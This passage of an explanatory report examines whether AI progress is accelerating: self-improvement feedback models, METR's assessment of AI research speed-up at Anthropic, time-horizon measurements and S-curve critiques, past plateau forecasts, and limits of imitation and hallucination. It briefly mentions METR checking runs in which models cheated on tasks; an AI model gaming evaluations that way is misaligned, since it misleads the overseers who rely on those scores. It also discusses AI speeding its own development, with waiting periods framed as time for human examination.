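| 1.5 times as much | 2 times as much | 12, 16, 21, 28 | Fades |
| 2 times as much | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Holds steady |
| 2.5 times as much | 2 times as much | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | Accelerates |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration. In the table, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would fit into five years. A shortage or a physical limit would have to break the pattern at some point, but growth could become extremely fast before then.

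To find out which case applies now, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on Epoch AI's index. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Because these gains compound, the 8.6-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro would make research 2.1 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with 3.3 times at the 15% threshold. On these figures, progress would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. However, they describe the calculation as rough and think the gain per point has been increasing.

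Progress can speed up well before it reaches that threshold, because a weak loop still adds to the growth that comes from new staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Progress can be rapid below 1, and a system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, so the speed of progress alone isn't enough to tell whether the loop sustains itself.

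### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the feedback has become comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

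The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the scores by a single jump, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The unreleased models make that explanation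 much less plausible.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

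Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. METR also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

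*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a twofold speed-up implies AI is helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. At the growth rates given at the start of this section, physical compute quadruples each year (2 doublings) and efficiency triples (about 1.6 doublings), for a total of 3.6 doublings of effective compute. Raising that total to 7.2 without buying chips any faster would require 5.2 doublings from efficiency, more than three times its old rate. Under Cotra's own assumptions, efficiency would have to grow two to three times as fast as before.

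Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in progress takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest ideas run out after some months at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is needed, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

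The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. If researchers can suddenly test far more ideas, a sensible company gives them more chips to do it with, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the following relation to show how much that matters:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To triple its rate of progress by adding only labour, Anthropic would need about 7.4 times as much. If it also tripled its research compute, three times the labour would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up is below half. METR is confident that training compute isn't the cause, but that doesn't rule out compute for experiments, which is a separate quantity. Tadepalli's objection depends on how much Anthropic expanded its experiments, though, and METR had access to internal data that Tadepalli did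 not.

### What could hold the feedback back

The technology writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, before METR's assessment. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

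The time experiments take to run limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of waiting for a training run to finish. An AI system that does the first part ten times as fast shortens the project from 10 days to 5.5. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would still take five days. Real-world testing adds more waiting, because a company learns whether a model is useful in a hospital or a law firm only after people there have worked with it.

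One of Naam's points now looks outdated, because METR's assessment suggests that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. The assessment doesn't refute the others, since the pace could double even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. Naam's figure of a five- to tenfold shortfall is less secure. It draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate was 9% against a threshold of 15%, a shortfall of less than twofold. Because the result depends so heavily on the choice of inputs, it can't settle whether the loop will sustain itself.

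The limit on experiments isn't rigid either, because good researchers choose more informative tests or learn from a small model what others would need a large one to discover. It is unclear how far skill can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from four laboratories between 2014 and 2024, but their two versions of the calculation gave conflicting answers. In a note for METR (2026), two contributors to the economics paper re-examined the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and several kinds of compute. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

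Other researchers are more confident that AI can keep speeding up its own development. The research group Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from historical data that fully automated research could outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Even if better software isn't enough, AI could also improve chip designs and then the factories that make chips, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* proposes. Improving hardware is slower, because factories take years to build, but it would relieve the shortage of compute that sceptics' arguments depend on.

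In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can't accelerate to infinity unless the time each generation of AI takes to help build the next shrinks towards zero. Today's laboratories are far from that, since training a large model takes three or four months by outside estimates. Amodei's proposed waiting period would set a legal minimum for the time between generations. With a wait of 75 days, at most five generations of much stronger models could each help to build the next in a year. Progress might still be very fast if each generation were a large step, but people would have time to examine each model before it began work on its successor.

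Progress could stall in another way even if the loop kept accelerating, because AI may improve only some parts of its own training. If AI can't improve a process that accounts for half the cost of a training run, perfecting the rest would at most halve the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this sort, which end when the parts AI hasn't improved dominate. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Making a program run faster is a checkable task, unlike deciding whether a merger is wise or a diagnosis is sound. METR's evidence from Anthropic comes mostly from well-specified tasks, so the doubled pace may not extend to such decisions.

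## Whether the measured trends are bending, and how past forecasts of a plateau did

The doubling time of METR's time horizon has shortened, whereas it would keep lengthening if AI capability were levelling off. How much to trust this result depends on how METR calculates the time horizon.

### From human working times to a trend

METR times professionals on each task and fits a curve to the AI models' results, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as two hours long. Each model attempts every task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated. In the fitted curve, the odds of success shrink by the same factor each time the task's length doubles.

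*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

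The ends of this table are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR finds the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's first data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the calculation with more tasks in January 2026.

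| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Kinniment and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

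### How solid the doubling time is

METR's time horizons are much less certain than its doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. For example, METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

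This makes sense because an error that changes all task times by the same proportion cancels out. If every human time were half what it should be, horizons of 4 minutes and 4 hours would become 8 minutes and 8 hours, still about six doublings apart. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler worries that METR may have given its harder tasks to its better professionals, but could not test this without data that METR holds.

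The choice of tasks matters more. METR's January revision lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which by itself shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The long tasks are also the least well measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

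Some of the speed-up could also come from the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons may have grown quickly with little gain in ability. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. The recent pace therefore doesn't depend on the easy range, though that range probably explains part of the contrast with earlier years.

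### The case that the curve has already bent

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data fit a flattening curve at least as well as an exponential. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a single S-curve:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is the release date, r sets how steeply the curve rises, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. In Ge and colleagues' fit, t₀ was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

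Their two-part model, with one S-curve for base ability and another for reasoning, multiplies the two:

horizon = scale × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Base ability comes mainly from pretraining, and the reasoning term is zero for models not trained to reason. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning models arrived, and gains from reasoning hid the slowdown for about two years. Without another breakthrough of the same size, total ability would then flatten too.

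OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits the first half of this story. The second half fits badly, because the loss began to fall quickly only in early 2026, more than a year after the supposed inflection.

### What the theorem implies about doubling times

Ge and colleagues' theorem about products of S-curves concerns the function

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

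where x is time and σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. There are k components, and their inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Before time 0, every component is growing exponentially, so f grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection, f lies between a quarter and 1 and has nowhere left to go. In between, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

In this middle stretch, the growth rate at time x is about k − x/α. It falls by one each time another component passes its inflection point. The table shows the exact result for three components with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

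| Time | Components past their inflection | Time needed to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 3 | 5.7 |

Progress continues throughout the first three rows, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. METR's doubling times, by contrast, have shortened. The theorem assumes that all the components are present from the start, but a new component that arrives later can raise the growth rate, as reasoning apparently did. Ge and colleagues say that we can judge whether to expect more new components only from knowledge of the field, not from the data.

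### Why the S-curve seemed to fit better

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, measuring time in minutes. The error was 27 for their single S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

But METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two standards can reverse the ranking. In an invented example, one model has a horizon of 5 minutes and another has a horizon of 170 minutes.

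| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 5-minute model | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Prediction for the 170-minute model | 165 minutes | 140 minutes |
| Mean squared error in minutes | 25 | 450 |
| Mean squared error in doublings | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Curve A is off by a factor of two on the weaker model, but it looks 18 times better than Curve B when error is measured in minutes. On that scale, the few newest models determine almost the entire score, and six years of earlier progress hardly count. The entire score of 340 for METR's exponential could have come from a 71-minute miss on one of the 15 models.

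Logarithms are the better choice because the uncertainty in a horizon is proportional to its size. On the original tasks, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 138 minutes, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281. A curve that comes within 5 minutes of such an estimate is mostly fitting noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they and METR minimised different errors and because they tested each curve on the data used to fit it. They present their curve as a plausible alternative to METR's and don't claim that it refutes METR's.

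METR gives another reason to distrust fitted ceilings. While growth still looks exponential, a small change in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

### The implied ceiling and the models that followed

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate where Ge and colleagues' single curve would level off. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

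METR had already measured a horizon above this ceiling before the preprint came out. In December 2025 it listed Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the preprint's 15 models, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. The confidence interval began at 110 minutes, so this result alone didn't rule out the ceiling. In early 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval that began at 5.3 hours. That measurement used the revised tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than before. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives 5.2 hours, still just below the interval. Within weeks of publication, there was therefore enough evidence to conclude that the single S-curve was almost certainly wrong.

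The two-part model is harder to test. Its projection matched METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, when the trend carried forward from GPT-5 gives a little over 7 hours. In the model, reasoning had passed its halfway point by then. If base ability had almost finished growing, the total could at most roughly double again, to about 15 hours. That is close to the limit of 16 hours beyond which METR considered its older tasks unreliable, so the new long tasks are important for judging the model. METR's November results show no flattening on coding and similar tasks, but they come only five months after reasoning should have begun to slow, which is too soon to settle the matter.

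### Shorter horizons inside the companies

Naam found that benchmark estimates of horizons were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google for the same models. The gaps are larger when the internal figures are compared with the best model available on 1 September. Naam estimates that model's horizon at an 80% success rate to be 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

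The two kinds of horizon differ in more than the place where someone measured them.

| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Self-contained, with clear instructions | Whatever researchers delegate |
| Human time | Mostly timed, for people new to the task | Estimated |
| Success | Usually an automatic test | Completion without human intervention |
| Selection | Fixed set | Changes as researchers change what they delegate |

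An agent that needs one correction from a researcher fails by OpenAI's standard, even if it has saved most of a day's work. METR also expects its professionals to take longer than someone who already knows the project would, which makes its horizons longer. Naam got the 26.7-hour figure by converting scores on Epoch AI's index, not from a METR measurement, and the figure lies well beyond the range in which METR trusted its older tasks.

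Naam's choice of an 80% success rate matters as well. The internal figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's kind of curve through those two points gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

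| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, especially at 80%, but the estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. A gap also remains at 50%. If success on benchmarks falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to about 16-fold.

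So Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a day doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a day's work. METR had warned of this too, because models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. But the internal data don't show a plateau, since success on two- to four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. It's unclear how much of that came from better models. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would inflate the gain, or begun to delegate harder ones, which would hide part of it. Success also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

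Anthropic uses a looser standard, under which Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This score also rose steeply, but it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

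### Paid projects and office work

Freelance work offers a test outside the AI companies. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

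This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have been improving only at automatically graded tests. The index is a percentage, so it must flatten eventually, and an S-curve that ends at 100% starts to slow at 50%, which is not far above the latest score.

Ordinary employment seems to be harder for the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two that top its capability index. Part of the difference may be that a freelancer gets a self-contained brief, much like METR's professionals, while an employee knows what the organisation has tried before and what its managers care about. Another reason may be that an employer expects consistently good work, while the freelance index counts each success separately, so an agent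 that satisfies clients 41% of the time still gets credit for those successes.

### How the plateau forecasts did

People have forecast a plateau several times since GPT-4, and METR's revised horizons allow a simple check of what happened next.

| Forecast | Best model METR had measured | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 4 minutes | 60 minutes, ten months later |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | About 12 hours, eleven months later |
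| August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 hours 34 minutes | About 12 hours, six months later |

The 2024 forecast came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he observed that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but barely moved with GPT-4 Turbo a year later. Because a score near 100% has little room to rise, he also looked at a *New York Times* word puzzle on which models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern. Several companies had also caught up with GPT-4, but none had clearly passed it.

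Marcus had found a real flat stretch. METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are almost identical, and GPT-4o, released a month after the article, reached only about 5 minutes. OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat too. But Marcus missed a different source of improvement, reasoning models. OpenAI released its first one five months after the article, and within nine months of GPT-4o's release the time horizon had grown about twelvefold.

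Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, expected progress on benchmarks to continue, but with steep diminishing returns and scores that reflected general intelligence less and less. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. Ruthenis thought language models would become useful tools by the 2030s without replacing most human labour, and that they would keep losing track over long chains of reasoning. That last expectation now looks wrong, given the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction that benchmark scores would diverge from practical usefulness has held up better. Naam's comparison and Epoch AI's office tasks support it, though the freelance results count against it. It is too early to judge the claims about the 2030s.

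GPT-5 prompted another round of doubt. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compared pretraining to building a car and later training to tuning it. In his analogy, companies had built a sedan (GPT-3) and then a sports car (GPT-4), but could no longer build much better cars and had to tune the ones they had. He concluded that later training would bring incrementally better products, not more large leaps. OpenAI's loss record for those years matches his account of pretraining, but his forecast was wrong, because later training kept producing large gains and pretraining improved again in 2026.

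Marcus and Newport each correctly saw one source of growth slow down, but wrongly assumed that total growth would slow too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* bases its expected plateau on a supposed limit of language models themselves rather than on that assumption, and the predicted date has not yet arrived.

These failed forecasts are weaker evidence against a plateau than they seem. Marcus first warned of a wall in 2022. If the true chance of a plateau had been 10% every year since then, there would still have been a 66% chance of four years without one. These false alarms are good reason to doubt anyone who says the plateau has arrived, but they can't show that none is coming.

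### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought it plausible that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring the time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large jump. METR's estimates passed 8 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, about half a year after August 2025.

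The best-known forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates its own development. In August 2025, contributors to tdo's thread found that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. It predicted that models would solve 85% of the problems on a programming test by the end of that month, but the best score was about 75%. One of its curves also predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

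Fifteen months later, people disagreed about which way *AI 2027* had erred. Naam calculated that the scenario's horizons, meaning the length of task an agent can complete alone, were more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the acceleration of AI research was several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because agents seem to have sped up research while they still needed frequent help. *AI 2027* links this speed-up to horizon length, and forecasts that use one to predict the other need care.

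Even cautious extrapolation has missed in the other direction, by predicting too little progress. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The older trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about half the median. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would bring the horizon to about 80 hours by December, twice the 40-hour figure. METR could not have confirmed such a number with its older tasks.

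### What surveys and official scenarios say

Official bodies still take the possibility of a plateau seriously. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* in 2026. It describes scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, all of them presented as plausible. This helps governments decide what to prepare for, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

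Researchers have sounded more doubtful about today's methods than the companies have. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They answered before most of the gains described here, and some have probably changed their minds. A researcher can also expect scaling to fall short of general intelligence and still expect models to improve for many years, so we can't tell from the survey how many expected progress to stop.

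## What imitating experts can achieve, and where it falls short of judgment

Models have improved quickly on self-contained tasks, but more slowly on work that requires knowing what matters to the organisation. This may be partly because pretraining teaches them what experts wrote, which leaves out much of what the experts saw and weighed before writing.

### A distribution over experts' answers

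When a pretrained model continues a set of medical notes, it assigns a probability to each diagnosis a doctor might have written next. Probabilistic simulation then draws an answer from those probabilities.

Suppose a set of records covers 1,000 patients with a severe headache. Of these, 980 had a migraine and 20 had bleeding around the brain, which is often fatal. Pain that peaks within a minute is a warning sign of a bleed. The doctors diagnosed 12 of the 20 bleeds and wrote "migraine" for the other 8.

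| | All patients | Pain peaked within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a migraine | 980 | 49 |
| Patients with a bleed | 20 | 18 |
| Bleeds the doctors diagnosed | 12 | 12 |
| True chance of a bleed | 2.0% | 27% |
| Chance that the notes say "bleed" | 1.2% | 18% |

A model that predicts these notes perfectly will put the chance of a bleed at 18% when the pain was sudden. It has learned a real warning sign, since sudden pain raises the probability fifteenfold. But its figure is too low, because the doctors mistook six bleeds with sudden pain for migraines and the model learned from those notes too. More pretraining on the same notes would not correct this, because 18% is an accurate prediction of the diagnoses they record.

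A doctor also has to decide whether to order a scan. If missing a bleed is twenty times as bad as ordering a needless scan, a scan makes sense whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 5%. Both 18% and 27% are well above that threshold, so the model's error does no harm here as long as someone compares the probability with the threshold. A model that gives only the most likely diagnosis will answer "migraine" every time, even though a scan is warranted.

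The model might still recommend the scan without weighing anything. If the notes show that doctors usually ordered scans for such patients, it will predict a scan. Imitation can therefore reproduce many good decisions, but it is less reliable when a patient is unlike any in the records, or when the doctor acted on something missing from the notes, such as how ill the patient looked.

### Simulators and role-players

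In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared a pretrained model to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but have no goals. The model can continue a text as a surgeon or as a quack, depending on which character the text so far suggests. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, takes a similar view and uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer without having picked one. If someone reruns the end of the game several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

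So when someone consults a model as an expert, its fluent opinion may not reflect a settled view. Two runs on the same case can produce incompatible recommendations, each with good-sounding reasons. The simulated expert can also perform worse than the model is capable of, because a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them, and a good predictor will continue it that way. This may be why planted mistakes led to new ones in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

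The description fits a raw pretrained model better than a finished product, because later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the others.

### Can an imitator beat the people it imitates?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model that only imitates experts can outperform the best expert in its data. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a chosen limit. The training data listed the moves of each game, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

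The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best players it was trained on.

The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices:

adjusted probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 / temperature)

In an invented position, 40% of players find the best move and 20% fall for each of three different blunders.

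| Temperature | Best move | The three blunders together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

At a temperature of 1, the model in effect picks a player at random and copies that player's move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model playing this way can't outperform the best player, because its performance is an average of the players' performances. At a low temperature, the model plays the move that is most common among the players. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common.

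Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few positions. Stockfish estimated that lowering it almost to zero raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to only 40.0% for the model trained on players rated up to 1000, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points.

Voting only removes errors that differ from one expert to the next. The same is true of averaging. If several engineers estimate how long a project will take, the typical error of their average is:

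√(shared error² + independent error² / number of engineers)

Suppose they all forget the same three-week delay, and each is also off by about four weeks for reasons of their own.

| Engineers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 weeks |
| 4 | 3.6 weeks |
| 16 | 3.2 weeks |
| 100 | 3.0 weeks |

A model that learned from a hundred such engineers would easily beat a typical one but still leave out the delay. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar limited their strongest chess model, because better players' moves vary less and so leave less random error to remove.

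They also prove that a model can combine specialists' knowledge. A model trained on the notes of a cardiologist and a dermatologist could beat both on a mixture of cases, provided that each specialist's errors outside their own field are scattered rather than always the same.

Chess is a favourable case because the list of moves determines the position, so the model has the same information as the players. Medical notes are incomplete. In the headache records, the doctors recognised two-thirds of the sudden bleeds, presumably from signs they didn't write down. A vote among similar notes returns "migraine" and loses that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say their results are no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

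### Why a good predictor still guesses

When a fact appears only once in the training text, a model has no other sources to average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that such facts force a calibrated predictor into error. A predictor is calibrated if the things it considers 20% likely happen 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, since misplaced confidence raises the loss.

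If 2,000 of the 10,000 birthday statements in a collection are about people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of new statements from the same source will be about people the collection doesn't mention. This follows from a statistical rule that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. A calibrated model trained on this collection must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can't work them out, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

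Kalai and three colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They showed that training would lead to errors even if every statement in the training text were true. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

The 2023 theorem is about recall and has little bearing on whether models can discover anything. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework has no separate notion of truth, and a fact is any statement that the source of the training text might contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, so a correct new theorem would count as a hallucination just as an invented birthday would.

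A finished model could avoid most of these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for the fact that it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − penalty × (1 − p)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
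|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know", which scores zero. With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such a penalty in their instructions.

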